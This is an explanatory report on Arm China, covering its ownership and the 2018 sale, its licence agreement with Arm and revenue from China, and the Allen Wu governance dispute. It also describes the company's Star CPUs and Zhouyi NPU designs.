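# Arm China (Arm Technology China): ownership, licensing role, own designs and export controls

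## What is Arm China, and how does it pass Arm's designs to Chinese chipmakers?

Arm China (安谋科技, formally Arm Technology (China) Co. Limited) is a Chinese company that licenses processor designs belonging to Arm, the British chip designer, to chipmakers in China. It took its present form in 2018, when Arm sold 51% of its Chinese subsidiary to a group of investors. Arm has since transferred the remaining 49% to an affiliate of its Japanese parent, SoftBank. Arm China operates independently of Arm, but the two companies still depend on each other. Arm China was Arm's largest customer in the year to March 2025, providing about 17% of its revenue, according to Arm's *Form 20-F* (2025), its annual report to the US securities regulator. Arm China also designs some processors of its own.

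### What Arm licenses

A processor is the part of a chip that carries out a program's instructions. Designing a good one takes a large team several years, so a company that wants to make a chip for a camera or a phone usually prefers not to start from scratch. In this line of business, Arm designs a processor once and licenses the design to many companies, but manufactures nothing itself. The customer gets a set of files describing a circuit, which engineers call an IP core ("IP" for intellectual property). The customer's engineers combine the core with the other parts of their chip, such as memory and radio circuits, and send the whole design to a factory.

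Arm earns money from each design in two ways. Customers pay a licence fee for the right to use the design, then a royalty on every chip sold that contains it, usually a percentage of the chip's price or a fixed sum per chip. Licence fees arrive early but unevenly, because a few big contracts can determine whether a quarter is good or bad. Royalties start only once the customer's chip is on the market, often years later, and continue for as long as it sells. Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) puts revenue for the year to March 2026 at $4,920 million. Royalties made up about $2.6 billion of that and licence fees about $2.3 billion, according to heise online's *ARM*. In July to September 2026, licence fees exceeded royalties, at $773 million compared with $670 million, according to AlphaSense's *ARM Holdings PLC Earnings*.

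Many customers now license packages of designs rather than one core at a time. At the end of March 2026, Arm had 56 active Total Access licences, which are subscriptions to a broad package of designs. It also had 329 active Flexible Access licences, which let smaller companies experiment at low cost and pay larger fees when they go to manufacture.

Besides finished cores, Arm licenses its architecture, or instruction set. This is a specification that lists the commands a processor must understand and the exact binary code for each, but it contains no circuit designs. Software written for the Arm instruction set will run on any processor that follows the specification, whoever designed the circuits. A company with an architecture licence therefore designs its own core, at its own expense, and can still run existing Arm software on it. A company with a licence for a finished core (an "implementation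 licence") also gets the circuit designs, so it doesn't have to design the core itself.

Arm earns more from licensing a finished core than from licensing its architecture. Architecture licensees also gain some independence from Arm, though how much is sometimes disputed in court. In 2022 Arm sued the American chipmaker Qualcomm over cores begun by Nuvia, a start-up that Qualcomm had bought. Arm had ended Nuvia's architecture licence and wanted the technology destroyed. A jury found in December 2024 that Qualcomm's own licence covered some of the technology, and in September 2025 the judge decided the remaining question in Qualcomm's favour. Arm has appealed.

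### The fund of 2017 and the sale of 2018

Chinese chipmakers used to license designs directly from Arm. For example, RDA, a Chinese chip designer, licensed the Cortex-A5, a small processor core for phones and similar devices, under a contract reproduced in Law Insider's *ANNEX 1 RDA TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* (2012). The contract is an annex to a general Technology Licence Agreement between RDA and Arm. The general agreement set the standing terms, and the annex added one design and prevailed where the two conflicted. A customer could add another core by signing another annex.

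The change began in 2017, when Arm and Hopu, a Chinese private equity firm, launched the jointly managed Hou An Innovation Fund. Press reports at the time listed China Investment Corporation (the country's sovereign wealth fund), the state-backed Silk Road Fund and Singapore's Temasek among its backers. The new Chinese company started operating in spring 2018, and in June SoftBank announced that Arm would sell 51% of it for $775.2 million, valuing the company at about $1.5 billion. *SoftBank ARM cedes control of China ops to consortium for $775 million*, a Reuters report that Nenni reposted on a chip-industry forum, named the Hou An fund as leader of the buyers. Arm was therefore selling control to a group whose lead investor it helped manage, which left it less separate from the Chinese company than the 51% figure suggests.

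SoftBank said that selling control of the business, which brought in a fifth of Arm's revenue, would improve Arm's opportunities in China. It said the venture would both license Arm's technology to Chinese companies and develop Arm technology locally. Having Chinese owners might make it easier to win Chinese customers who worry about depending on a foreign supplier, but that does not explain why the Chinese side needed a majority.

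Clarke (2023), in *Arm IPO filing reveals depth of Chinese risk*, wrote that Arm had given up its majority "presumably under pressure" from Beijing. Clarke inferred this from the deal's structure and cited no document or witness. The timing gave the idea some support. On 1 June 2018, days before SoftBank's announcement, the European Union brought a complaint against China at the World Trade Organization, objecting to rules that in its view kept foreign companies from licensing technology to Chinese partners on freely negotiated terms. The complaint shows that European officials thought pressure of this kind was common, but it was not about Arm in particular and is very little evidence that Beijing forced this sale.

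A third possible motive is SoftBank's debt of $147 billion. Design & Reuse's *Control of Arm's China business transferred to Chinese investors* mentioned talk of listing the Chinese company on a stock exchange, which might help to reduce that debt. The $775 million from the sale was tiny by comparison, so if SoftBank's motive was financial, it was more likely the hoped-for listing than the sale itself. These motives are compatible, and the public record does not show how much each one mattered.

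### The licence agreement, step by step

When Arm sold a majority of Arm China, it kept its intellectual property, including the designs, and gave Arm China the right to pass some of it on under a contract called the intellectual property license agreement (IPLA). Outsiders know its terms mainly from Arm's summaries for investors, in the 2025 annual report and the prospectus for its 2023 stock market listing. These summaries are written to warn shareholders of risks, so they focus on what could go wrong and leave out the prices.

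Arm licenses certain designs to Arm China, which sublicenses them to customers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. Arm's annual report describes this as "certain exclusive rights to sublicense certain of our IP". The two uses of "certain" mean that the agreement, the IPLA, does not cover everything Arm owns, and that Arm China is not the only possible supplier of everything it does cover. When new managers were appointed at Arm China in 2022, Arm called the company its "exclusive commercial distribution channel" for Chinese licensees. That statement was meant to reassure customers, so the more guarded wording in the annual report is the safer guide. The report also warns that Arm's relationship with Arm China could deteriorate if Arm licensed designs to Chinese customers outside the IPLA, a warning that would make little sense if the contract ruled out such licensing altogether.

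The grant, as Arm describes it, covers designs. Since March 2026 Arm has also sold a finished chip, a server processor called the AGI CPU. In September, Caixin's *Arm Lands Lenovo, ByteDance Unit as First China Customers for AGI Chip* (2026) reported that its first Chinese buyers were the computer maker Lenovo and Volcengine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner ByteDance. Companies that buy the finished chip don't need a sublicence, so Arm has a second way into the Chinese market, and nothing in Arm's account of the IPLA obliges it to share this business with Arm China.

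A Chinese chipmaker that wants an Arm core signs a sublicence with Arm China, so its right to use the design depends on the rights Arm has given Arm China. Some of Arm's fastest server cores also need a government export licence before they can go to China. For other cores, the customer pays Arm China, which then pays Arm.

Arm says the sums Arm China owes it are "determined based on the financial information that Arm China provides to us". Arm's summaries give no percentage, so the public cannot work out how much Arm China keeps from each licence. Arm relies on all its royalty customers to report how many chips they have sold, but in China there is an extra step. The chipmaker reports to Arm China, which then reports to Arm, and an error or delay at either stage reduces the payment Arm receives.

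To guard against that, Arm checks whether the figures look reasonable, and the IPLA gives it the right to audit Arm China's activities. Audits work only if Arm China opens its books, and Arm says it has had trouble getting timely and accurate information in the past, though it believes this is now resolved. Arm China also holds important Arm designs and customer data on its own separate computer systems. Apart from the audits and the contract's protections, Arm has no independent way to check how well Arm China guards them.

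If a third party claims that an Arm design infringes its patents or other rights, Arm must indemnify both Arm China and the Chinese customer for the resulting damages and costs. This protects the customer even though it has no contract with Arm, and it exposes Arm to legal risk from licences that Arm China negotiated. Arm warns that the liability could be significant.

The IPLA also restricts what Arm China may design for itself.

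### One imaginary licence

An example makes the order of events easier to follow. Every figure in it is invented, including the split between the two companies.

Suppose a chipmaker in Shenzhen wants a small Arm CPU for a doorbell camera. It signs a sublicence with Arm China, pays a $2 million fee and receives the design files. Two years later it starts selling its chip at $5. It sells 40 million, for $200 million in all, and owes Arm China a 2% royalty, which is another $4 million. If the IPLA let Arm China keep a tenth of the $6 million it has collected, it would send $5.4 million to Arm in Britain and keep $600,000.

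Arm would record the $5.4 million as revenue from China, but not all at once, because the licence fee comes about two years before most of the royalties. The cash might arrive even later. Arm acknowledges that Chinese rules on moving money out of the country have already affected when it gets paid.

If the chipmaker reports only 30 million chips, the royalty falls to $3 million and Arm loses $900,000 without anyone at Arm noticing an error. An audit of Arm China might not find the mistake, because its books would match what the chipmaker reported, so someone would have to check the chipmaker itself.

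### How much Arm earns from China

China's share of Arm's revenue fell from 25% in the year to March 2023 to 22% the year after and 19% in the year to March 2025. (Arm counts Hong Kong and Macau with the mainland and leaves out Taiwan.) Revenue from China still rose in dollar terms throughout, according to Stock Analysis' *Arm Holdings plc (FRA:O9T)* (2026), a financial data page. The table shows those dollar amounts beside what Arm says it earned through Arm China.

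| Year to March | Arm's total revenue | PRC revenue | PRC share | Revenue under the IPLA | Arm China's share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $2,030m | $428m | 21% | – | 20% |
| 2022 | $2,700m | $476m | 18% | – | 18% |
| 2023 | $2,679m | $657m | 25% | $649.0m | 24% |
| 2024 | $3,233m | $697m | 22% | $670.8m | 21% |
| 2025 | $4,007m | $749m | 19% | $670.4m | 17% |

Arm's revenue from China grew by 14% between the years ending in March 2023 and March 2025. China's share of revenue fell only because revenue from everywhere else grew faster, by about 61%. The share fell from a peak of 25% in the year to March 2023. It had been 18% the year before, lower than in either of the two years after the peak. Comparisons across March 2022 need some care, however, because Arm says it consolidated Arm China's results in its own accounts until it transferred its stake that month.

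The last two columns show that a growing part of Arm's Chinese revenue comes from outside the IPLA. Arm says that "substantially all" of this revenue comes through the agreement. That was plainly true in the year to March 2023, when only about $8 million did not. The amount outside the agreement rose to some $26 million the following year and to $79 million, a tenth of the total, in the year to March 2025. In that last year, Chinese revenue rose by $52 million while revenue under the IPLA did not rise. Arm attributes the growth mainly to royalties and does not break down the part earned outside the agreement. It does say that its Chinese revenue includes some "direct revenues", and these seem to be what is growing. If Arm bills Lenovo and Volcengine for server chips itself, the amount earned outside the agreement should grow further.

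In its accounts, Arm assigns revenue to the country where the customer is headquartered, wherever the chips end up. When Xiaomi, a Chinese company, sells a phone with a Qualcomm chip in Beijing, the royalty on that chip counts as American revenue. Elsewhere in the same annual report, Arm says its Chinese revenue includes money from foreign companies that sell into China. The figures fit the first description better, because at least 90% of the total came through an agreement that serves Chinese customers. On that reading, the 19% figure understates how much Arm depends on Chinese buyers of phones and other devices.

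Arm also pays Arm China, though in smaller amounts. In the year to March 2025 Arm recorded $59.4 million in expenses under a service-sharing arrangement with Arm China, down from $74.1 million the year before, and collected $1.2 million in rent from it. At the end of that March Arm China owed Arm $294.5 million, up from $181.1 million a year earlier, although revenue under the IPLA had stayed flat. The balance had risen from roughly 99 days' worth of that revenue to 160. Arm set aside $16 million in case some of it was never paid, after setting aside nothing the year before. This provision suggests that Arm saw at least some risk, but the large balance does not prove that anyone paid late, since a big licence signed in March would also have raised it.

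Arm's total revenue grew by another 23% in the year to March 2026. Its five largest customers, a group that includes Arm China and SoftBank, supplied about 57% of it. In April to June 2026, revenue from China fell to $200 million, from $209 million a year earlier. China's share of Arm's total revenue also fell, from just under 20% of $1,053 million to 15.5% of $1,289 million. Most of the drop in share still reflects growth elsewhere, since the share would have fallen to 16.2% even if Chinese revenue had stayed at $209 million.

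Part of the growth elsewhere came from Arm's parent, SoftBank. Arm's *Form 6-K* (2026), the report for that quarter, puts revenue from all related parties at $388 million. If all of Arm China's payments count as Chinese revenue, it can account for no more than about $200 million of this. That leaves at least about $188 million from other related parties, presumably mostly SoftBank's companies. SoftBank may now bring Arm nearly as much revenue as all of China. The $9 million fall is too small to establish a trend, because signing one licence a month later can move more than that from one quarter to the next.

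## Who owns and controls Arm China?

No shareholder owns a majority of Arm China. The largest is Acetone Limited, which SoftBank controls, with about 48%. Hopu, the Chinese private equity firm behind the 2018 purchase, indirectly owns about 35%, and other Chinese parties hold the remaining 17% or so. Arm published this breakdown in May 2025 and put Acetone's stake at 48.2% in July 2026.

Arm no longer directly holds shares in Arm China. It owns a 10% non-voting stake in Acetone, which gives it an indirect interest of about 4.8% in Arm China.

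Arm China's shareholders own the company and its directors make the major decisions, but neither group has always controlled the managers who run it day to day. For nearly two years, from 2020 to 2022, a chief executive whom the board had dismissed continued to run the company.

### What SoftBank's 48% gives it

The Chinese shareholders together hold about 52%, so they can outvote SoftBank if they agree. But they have not always agreed. In 2020 Hopu sided with Arm against the chief executive, Allen Wu, and press reports have linked Wu to companies among the other Chinese shareholders. If SoftBank, Hopu and the other Chinese shareholders each vote as a block, with one vote per share, any two can outvote the third, so Hopu's 35% gives it as much voting power as SoftBank's 48%.

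SoftBank is weaker on the board, where its affiliate may appoint only a minority of the directors. The other directors can outvote them by voting together. Some measures need the agreement of every director or of a supermajority (a share of the votes well above half), and SoftBank's directors can't pass those alone either. They can presumably block a measure that needs every director's consent, but that doesn't let SoftBank tell Arm China's managers what to do.

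Rene Haas, Arm's chief executive, was also a director of Arm China in May 2025, appointed by SoftBank because Arm has no right to a seat of its own. In April 2026 Haas became chief executive of SoftBank Group International, which manages some of SoftBank's portfolio companies. Arm expects that job to be limited and part-time. The job brings Arm closer to SoftBank, its parent, but gives neither company more votes at Arm China.

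This is why Arm says that neither it nor SoftBank controls Arm China. The statement warns investors, but it also serves Arm's interests, since it is harder to blame Arm for the conduct of a company it does not control. The same report warns that losing certain lawsuits could reduce SoftBank's "ability to conduct effective oversight of Arm China", so SoftBank evidently has some oversight. Still, the terms Arm describes amount to influence rather than control, and the dispute with Wu showed that even a large majority could do little.

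### Why Allen Wu stayed after the board's vote

Wu had led Arm's business in China before the joint venture, and became the new company's chairman and chief executive. In June 2020 the board voted to dismiss Wu, seven to one according to press reports, and named Ken Phua and Phil Tang interim co-chief executives.

Arm and Hopu explained the decision in a joint statement. They said that a whistleblower and several current and former employees had complained, and that an investigation had found undisclosed conflicts of interest and breaches of the employee handbook. Press reports traced the alleged conflict to Alphatecture, an investment firm that Wu had set up and that reportedly invested in Arm China's customers. Someone who negotiates licence terms with chipmakers and also invests in some of them has a reason to give those companies a better deal.

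Wu did not accept dismissal by the board. Arm China, which Wu still controlled, said publicly that it was an independent company registered under Chinese law, that Wu remained in charge and that business was continuing as normal. The statement did not address the allegation about Alphatecture.

Wu could hold out because he had the company seal and was the company's legal representative. Under Chinese company law and practice, the seal is a registered stamp that shows a document is the company's own act. Banks, courts and government offices generally expect to see it, much as they might expect an authorised signature elsewhere. The legal representative is a person named in the government's company register who can bind the company by signing for it.

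The board's vote may have been valid, but the interim chief executives it appointed had no quick way to act on it, because Wu had the company seal and the register still named him. If they had told Arm China's bank that they now controlled its accounts, the bank would have looked for the seal and checked the register. Changing the register would normally have required an application stamped with the same seal, and a lawsuit in the company's own name would have met a similar obstacle.

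Based on 2025 shareholdings, SoftBank's company and Hopu together own about 83% of Arm China. In 2020 the equivalent owners, Arm and Hopu, were on the same side and nearly the whole board supported them, but Wu still ran the company day to day until 2022.

### The transfer of Arm's stake and the new managers

In February 2022 SoftBank's attempt to sell Arm to the American chipmaker Nvidia collapsed, and SoftBank said it would list Arm on a stock exchange instead. On 28 March, Arm transferred its whole stake in Arm China to Acetone. The stake was by then 48.2%, down from the 49% Arm had kept in 2018.

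Arm's accounts probably link the two events. A company must publish audited figures to sell shares to the public in the United States. While Arm owned nearly half of Arm China, its figures depended partly on Arm China's, and Arm had trouble getting timely and accurate information from it. After the transfer, Arm had only a small indirect investment to value. It still needed Arm China's reports to work out what it was owed for licences, but that is a much smaller task than accounting for nearly half of another company's profits and losses. Arm's shares began trading on Nasdaq in September 2023.

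SoftBank controls both Arm and Acetone, so the transfer kept the stake within the group. It made Arm easier to list but did not change who ran Arm China.

In late April 2022 the authorities in Shenzhen, where Arm China is registered, recorded Liu Renchen as its legal representative in place of Wu. Liu, who came from a research institute of Tsinghua University in Shenzhen, became co-chief executive with Eric Chen of SoftBank's Vision Fund. The new managers could now show banks and customers an official record that they represented the company, which mattered more than another board vote could have. It is not publicly known why the authorities acted then, almost two years after the board's vote.

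Chen's appointment put a former SoftBank employee in Arm China's management, which is slightly at odds with the claim that SoftBank has no control. But Chen shared the job with Liu, and SoftBank has no right to give orders to a former employee.

Since April 2022, Wu and entities Wu effectively controls have brought several lawsuits in China over Arm China's governance and the actions of its board. By May 2025, Arm China had won every case decided by a trial court, though some of those decisions could still be appealed. Arm treats the cases as a continuing risk because a defeat on appeal could force further changes in how the company is governed and managed.

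### Did Arm China "go rogue"?

In August 2021, while Wu was still in charge, the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis wrote that Arm China had gone "completely rogue" and called the affair a heist. The phrase spread widely, and people still repeat it. This account claims both that the company's managers escaped its owners' control and that they took Arm's technology, but the record supports the first claim much better than the second.

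Wu defied the board, and Arm lost reliable access to the company's figures. Calling this "rogue" is fair, if colourful, but that period ended in 2022.

Arm China had Arm's designs because Arm had licensed them to it, and it had many of Arm's customers by agreement. According to Arm, after the 2018 sale a substantial proportion of the contracts held by Arm's former Chinese subsidiary passed to Arm China, and Arm became entitled to a share of the revenue from them. Where contracts did not move, Arm had to share revenue with Arm China. Much of what might look like a seizure was therefore part of the original deal, and a claim of theft would need more evidence.

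The payments are also evidence against the idea that Arm China was stolen. Arm's revenue from China rose by 11% in the year to March 2022, while Wu was refusing to step down. In the year to March 2026, Arm recorded $791 million from Arm China, 18% more than the year before.

Arm warns that it can't fully check how Arm China protects Arm's designs, but it mentions "theft, loss or misuse" only as a possibility. The lack of an accusation doesn't prove that nothing was misused, particularly as Arm could not see everything that happened under Wu. But Arm has to tell its shareholders about serious known risks, and a known theft of its main asset would be hard to leave out.

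### Late payments and unreliable information

Arm considers its past trouble getting information from Arm China resolved, but can't promise it won't return. Arm China has also paid Arm late, and Arm had to spend company resources to collect what it was owed. Arm calls these payment problems "historical" and says they had no material effect on its operations, but does not say it has fixed them.

At the end of March 2026 Arm China owed Arm $296.5 million, almost the same as a year earlier. Revenue had grown, so the debt equalled about 137 days of revenue, down from 160. But over the same year, the sum Arm had set aside in case Arm China did not pay rose from $16 million to $28.3 million. That was about nine-tenths of the $31 million Arm had set aside for all its customers, although Arm China accounted for only 22% of the money customers owed.

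Arm also publishes the loss rates it uses, and these are higher for China than elsewhere:

| Days overdue | Expected loss, China | Expected loss, rest of world |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 | 0% | 0% |
| 91–180 | 2.44% | 0.08% |
| 181–365 | 2.44% | 0.23% |
| More than 365 | 100% | 100% |

These rates allow a rough estimate of how much of the debt is old. If none of the $296.5 million had been more than a year overdue, the allowance could not have exceeded about $7 million. For it to reach $28.3 million, at least about $22 million must have been more than a year overdue. This assumes that Arm applied the published rates mechanically. It may have judged a particular disputed bill separately, so the estimate is suggestive at best. Even so, an allowance of this size makes it unlikely that late payment is entirely in the past.

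Little had changed by the end of June 2026, when Arm China owed Arm $308.3 million and Arm had left the allowance at $28.3 million.

### The present management and the prospect of a listing

Liu and Chen's joint leadership had ended by November 2025, when Chen Feng was speaking for Arm China as its chief executive. The company's governing arrangements give SoftBank a minority on the board, so a new chief executive does not by itself change that.

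Arm and Arm China still share some work. Arm recorded $63 million of costs from Arm China in the year to March 2026, mostly for staff. In the following quarter it ended one agreement under which Arm China provided outsourced services, at a cost of $6.8 million. Arm gives no reason for ending it. Its spending under the wider service-sharing arrangement rose that quarter, so ending the agreement was probably not the start of a general separation.

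Arm China has not listed on a stock exchange, although people were already discussing a listing in 2018. Its shares had no market price in June 2026, so Arm had to estimate the value of its holding. Wu's lawsuits would complicate a listing, because investors would want to know that the people selling them shares had the legal right to run the company. SoftBank and Hopu may still want a listing because it would make it easier for them to sell, but there is no confirmed date or exchange.

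### What the company might be worth

At the end of June 2026, Arm valued its 10% stake in Acetone at $51.5 million, which implies a value of $515 million for all of Acetone. If Acetone's only significant asset is its 48.2% stake in Arm China, the whole of Arm China would be worth about $1.07 billion ($515 million divided by 0.482).

In 2018 the buyers paid $775.2 million for 51% of Arm China, which implied a value of about $1.52 billion for the whole company. On these figures, its value has fallen by roughly 30% in eight years, before adjusting for inflation.

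The comparison probably exaggerates the fall in Arm China's value. The 2018 buyers were paying for a majority, and buyers usually pay more per share for control. Arm's 10% of Acetone carries no votes, and Acetone has only a minority of Arm China. If Arm had marked its holding down by a fifth for these reasons, Arm China would be worth about $1.34 billion without the discount, only 12% less than in 2018. The calculation also assumes that Acetone has no large debts or other large assets. Arm calls the stake in Arm China Acetone's "primary asset", which suggests that Acetone has no other large assets but doesn't show whether it has borrowed money.

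Arm's valuation method adds to the uncertainty. Arm values Acetone mainly by comparing it with similar listed companies, or by forecasting future cash when it has enough information. In June 2026 it used 0.8 to 1.0 times the past year's revenue, down from 0.9 to 1.1 times in March. The middle of that range fell by 10%, and the value of Arm's holding fell by 9%, from $56.5 million to $51.5 million. The lower multiple therefore accounts for nearly all of the drop, which does not suggest that Arm China's sales were shrinking. If the multiple applies to Arm China's own revenue, a value of $1.07 billion would mean annual sales of very roughly $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion, ignoring any cash or debt.

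## What does Arm China design itself?

Arm China designs small CPUs (the Star line), AI processors (Zhouyi), video processors (Linglong) and security circuits (Shanhai). It licenses them much as it licenses Arm's designs. The AI processors are largely independent of Arm, but the Star CPUs use Arm's instruction set and probably need Arm's permission.

### What the contract allows

Under its licence agreement with Arm (the IPLA), as Arm described it in May 2025, Arm China may not develop microprocessor cores and needs Arm's consent to develop products derived from Arm's designs. It may develop other products on its own, even if they compete with Arm's. These terms may have changed since then.

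The limits protect Arm's main business. Arm China holds the design files for many Arm cores and knows which Chinese companies use them, so it would be well placed to build a rival CPU. Arm still warns investors that Arm China could draw customers away with the products it is free to develop.

Arm China has a financial reason to design its own AI processors. It has to share what it earns from Arm's designs, but would presumably keep the whole fee for a processor of its own. However, it would also have to pay the engineers, and designing a processor can take years and may not succeed.

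### The Star CPUs

Star CPUs are for microcontrollers, the small, cheap chips that run devices such as thermostats, motor controllers and fitness bands. These chips have little memory and are often battery-powered. Arm's own designs for this market are the Cortex-M family, and each Star model has a close counterpart in it.

| Star model | Arm counterpart | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| STAR-MC1 | Closest to Cortex-M33 | First model |
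| STAR-MC2 | Cortex-M52 | Adds Helium, for faster AI and signal processing |
| STAR-MC3 | Cortex-M42 | Similar speed to MC2, with less area and power |

STAR-MC1 uses Armv8-M, the same version of Arm's instruction set as the Cortex-M33. MindMotion, a Chinese microcontroller maker, built STAR-MC1 into the MM32F5270, a general-purpose chip.

STAR-MC2 is the Cortex-M52 under another name, according to e-works' *安谋科技Arm China闪耀WAIC*, an account of Arm China at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. STAR-MC2 added Helium, a set of Arm instructions that each work on several numbers at once. One Helium instruction can do four multiplications that would take four ordinary instructions. This helps with sound, sensor readings and small neural networks, which repeat the same operation on long lists of numbers. Zhu Xiaoming, who runs Arm China's CPU products, said Helium made machine learning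 three times as fast on average as on the previous generation. 钛媒体's *安谋科技公开新一代NPU架构 并牵头发起开源AI操作系统联盟*, a report from the same conference, gives this figure and adds that some tasks ran more than eight times as fast.

Arm China and Arm developed STAR-MC3 together. In November 2026 Arm added it to its worldwide range as the Cortex-M42, while Arm China uses the Star name in China. *安谋科技深度解析Arm Cortex-M42，发布“星辰100e”AIoT原型平台，助力打造AI性能更强的嵌入式设计* (辛, 2026) describes it as an upgrade for makers of chips with the older Cortex-M4 or Cortex-M33. STAR-MC3 connects to the rest of the chip through AHB, a connection standard common in microcontrollers, so these makers can keep much of their existing design. They can also add their own instructions for a task their chip performs often.

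According to Arm's figures, reported in 凤凰网's *安谋科技发布“星辰100e”AIoT原型平台* (2026), the M42 is up to three times as fast as the M33 on Helium-style calculations and twice as energy-efficient. It takes up 10% less silicon than the M52 and uses 15% less power at similar speed. The M52 comparison is for one 22-nanometre manufacturing process and a clock speed of 150 MHz, so the savings could be larger or smaller on a chip made differently. They are modest, but using 10% less silicon can be worthwhile in a cheap chip that sells in the millions.

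### How far the "self-developed" label fits

钛媒体 calls the Star CPUs "自研", or self-developed. Arm China did at least part of the design work, and Arm chose to sell STAR-MC3 worldwide. But every Star CPU runs Arm's instruction set, and the two newer models also use Arm's Helium technology.

The label is also hard to reconcile with the IPLA. If Arm China is not allowed to develop microprocessor cores, it is unclear how it can have a line of CPUs at all. The most likely explanation is that the Star CPUs are derived from Arm's designs and that Arm agreed to them. Alternatively, the contract may treat small microcontroller cores differently from "microprocessor cores", or make a specific exception for Star. Arm's short summary of the contract does not show which explanation is correct.

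Arm clearly consented to STAR-MC3, at least, because it developed the core jointly with Arm China and now licenses it to its own customers, including under its Flexible Access and Total Access licences. A European chipmaker can therefore license from Arm a CPU that engineers in China helped design. It is not public how the two companies divided the work, or whether Arm China earns anything when Arm licenses the core abroad.

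"Jointly developed" therefore describes STAR-MC3 better than "self-developed". Under the present contract, Arm China would probably have trouble developing a successor if Arm refused to cooperate. It would not need Arm's consent for a new Zhouyi processor that did not use Arm's technology.

### How an NPU speeds up a neural network

Zhouyi processors are NPUs, which specialise in the arithmetic of neural networks. A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a picture, and passes it through a series of layers. To produce each output, a layer multiplies every input by a weight, a stored number learned in training, and adds up the results.

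A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so it needs a million multiplications. A CPU that does four at a time would need 250,000 steps. An NPU with 256 multipliers would need about 3,900, or 64 times fewer. The multipliers can all work at the same time because no multiplication depends on the result of another.

An NPU can't replace the CPU, which still has to run the device's other software and assign tasks to the NPU. The NPU also needs a steady supply of weights. Its multipliers sit idle until data arrives, so designers put some fast memory close to them.

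The rate at which weights arrive from memory often limits a language model's speed. 雷峰网's *CPU加速AI普及，GPU首次加AI，Arm为何把NPU留给伙伴？*, a September 2026 report on Arm's new phone designs, distinguishes two stages. When a model reads the user's question, it can process many words together, so speed depends mainly on arithmetic. When it writes an answer, it produces one piece of text at a time and has to fetch its weights from memory again for each piece, so adding multipliers does little to speed up this stage.

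### Why 4-bit numbers save memory

One remedy is to store each weight in fewer bits. Many models use 16 bits per weight, while FP4, a format that the newest Zhouyi design supports, uses four. Four bits allow only 16 patterns, which in the usual version of FP4 stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign.

Suppose a model has the weights 0.9, −2.2, 3.4 and 5.1. Rounded to the nearest FP4 values, they become 1, −2, 3 and 6. The four weights now take up 16 bits in total instead of 64, but they are less accurate, and the last is off by almost a fifth. Real systems reduce the error by storing a shared scale factor for each small group of weights, which takes a little extra memory.

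The saving matters more now that small models have become useful. Zhu said that in 2022 a model needed hundreds of billions of weights to score 60 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and that by 2026 it needed close to one billion. The table compares the formats for a model of that size on a hypothetical device that reads 50 gigabytes from memory per second. A token is a word or part of a word.

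| Bits per weight | Memory for 1 billion weights | Most tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 GB | 25 |
| 8 | 1 GB | 50 |
| 4 | 0.5 GB | 100 |

The last column assumes that the device reads every weight once per token and that nothing else slows it down, so a real device would be slower. The ratio between the rows is more reliable than the speeds. Using fewer bits can also make the model's answers worse. Daniel Lu, who manages CPU products at Arm, told 雷峰网 that developers can limit this loss of quality by accounting for the low-precision numbers when they train the model.

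### The Zhouyi line up to the X3

Chinese companies have used Zhouyi NPUs in chips for several years. Allwinner put an early version in the R329, a chip for smart speakers, and CIX Technology used a later one in the P1, a chip for personal computers. The P1's NPU can perform about 29 trillion operations per second.

Arm China introduced the Zhouyi X3 for large AI models in November 2025. The X3 can perform 8 to 80 trillion operations per second on 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8), depending on the size the customer chooses. Each core can take in up to 256 gigabytes of data per second. The X3 supports number formats from 4 to 32 bits, so a developer can store most of a model in FP4 and use a larger format for the parts that need more accuracy.

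These are the design's upper limits, and a finished chip may not reach them. The chipmaker decides how many cores to include, how fast they run and which memory to connect. A cheap chip with slow memory could contain an X3 and still generate text slowly.

By November 2026 the X3 had "design wins" in data centres, in robots and other machines, and in small devices, according to 看点时报's *安谋科技亮相ICCAD 2026高峰论坛* (2026), a promotional account of a chip-design conference in Beijing. A design win means that a customer has chosen the design for a chip, which may not go on sale until much later. Chen Feng, Arm China's chief executive, announced that an X3-based chip for devices would soon enter mass production, and called it the first of its kind in China to support FP4. In the article's account, Chen did not name the chipmaker.

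The next version is the X3-Pro, which Arm China showed in July 2026. Its Lite, Premium and Subsys series cover uses from low-power devices to heavier AI work. All three use the same software, so a company that had adapted its AI model to one X3-Pro chip could reuse most of that work when switching to another.

In July, 智东西's *安谋科技WAIC爆更* (2026) described the X3-Pro as formally released, while 钛媒体 said it was still in development. 钛媒体's account is more convincing, because in November the promotional article still described the X3-Pro as coming soon.

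The stages are easy to confuse in Arm China's announcements, so the table separates them.

| Design | Stage in November 2026 | Example or expected date |
|---|---|---|
| STAR-MC1 | Chips in production | MindMotion MM32F5270 |
| STAR-MC3 | Available to license | In Arm's range as Cortex-M42 |
| Earlier Zhouyi NPUs | Chips in production | Allwinner R329, CIX P1 |
| Zhouyi X3 | Chosen by customers | First FP4 device chip due soon |
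| Zhouyi X3-Pro | Announced | Due soon |
| Linglong "Wudang" video processor | Announced | Early 2027 |

### Zhouyi beside Arm's NPUs and a data-centre chip

Arm's own NPUs are called Ethos. The Ethos-U55, which is for microcontrollers, has at most 256 multipliers. At 1 GHz, it can perform up to about half a trillion operations per second, counting each multiplication and each addition as one operation. The smallest version of Arm China's X3 is about 16 times as fast, and the largest is about 160 times as fast.

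Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, shows how far the X3 still is from the hardware that runs the biggest AI models.

| Processor | Main use | Operations per second | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm Ethos-U55 | Microcontrollers | Up to 0.5 trillion | Depends on the chip |
| Zhouyi X3 | From small devices to servers | 8–80 trillion | Up to 256 GB/s per core |
| Nvidia H100 | Data centres | About 1,980 trillion | 3,350 GB/s |

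The Ethos speed is for 8-bit whole numbers, while the other two are for 8-bit floating-point numbers. The largest X3 does about a twenty-fifth as much arithmetic per second as one H100. Data centres connect thousands of such chips, and Nvidia has since released faster ones. A chipmaker could put several X3s on one chip, but would then have to supply them all with data and connect the chips to each other, which is much of the difficulty in designing data-centre chips. The X3 is much better suited to running a trained model in a car or a computer than to training a large one.

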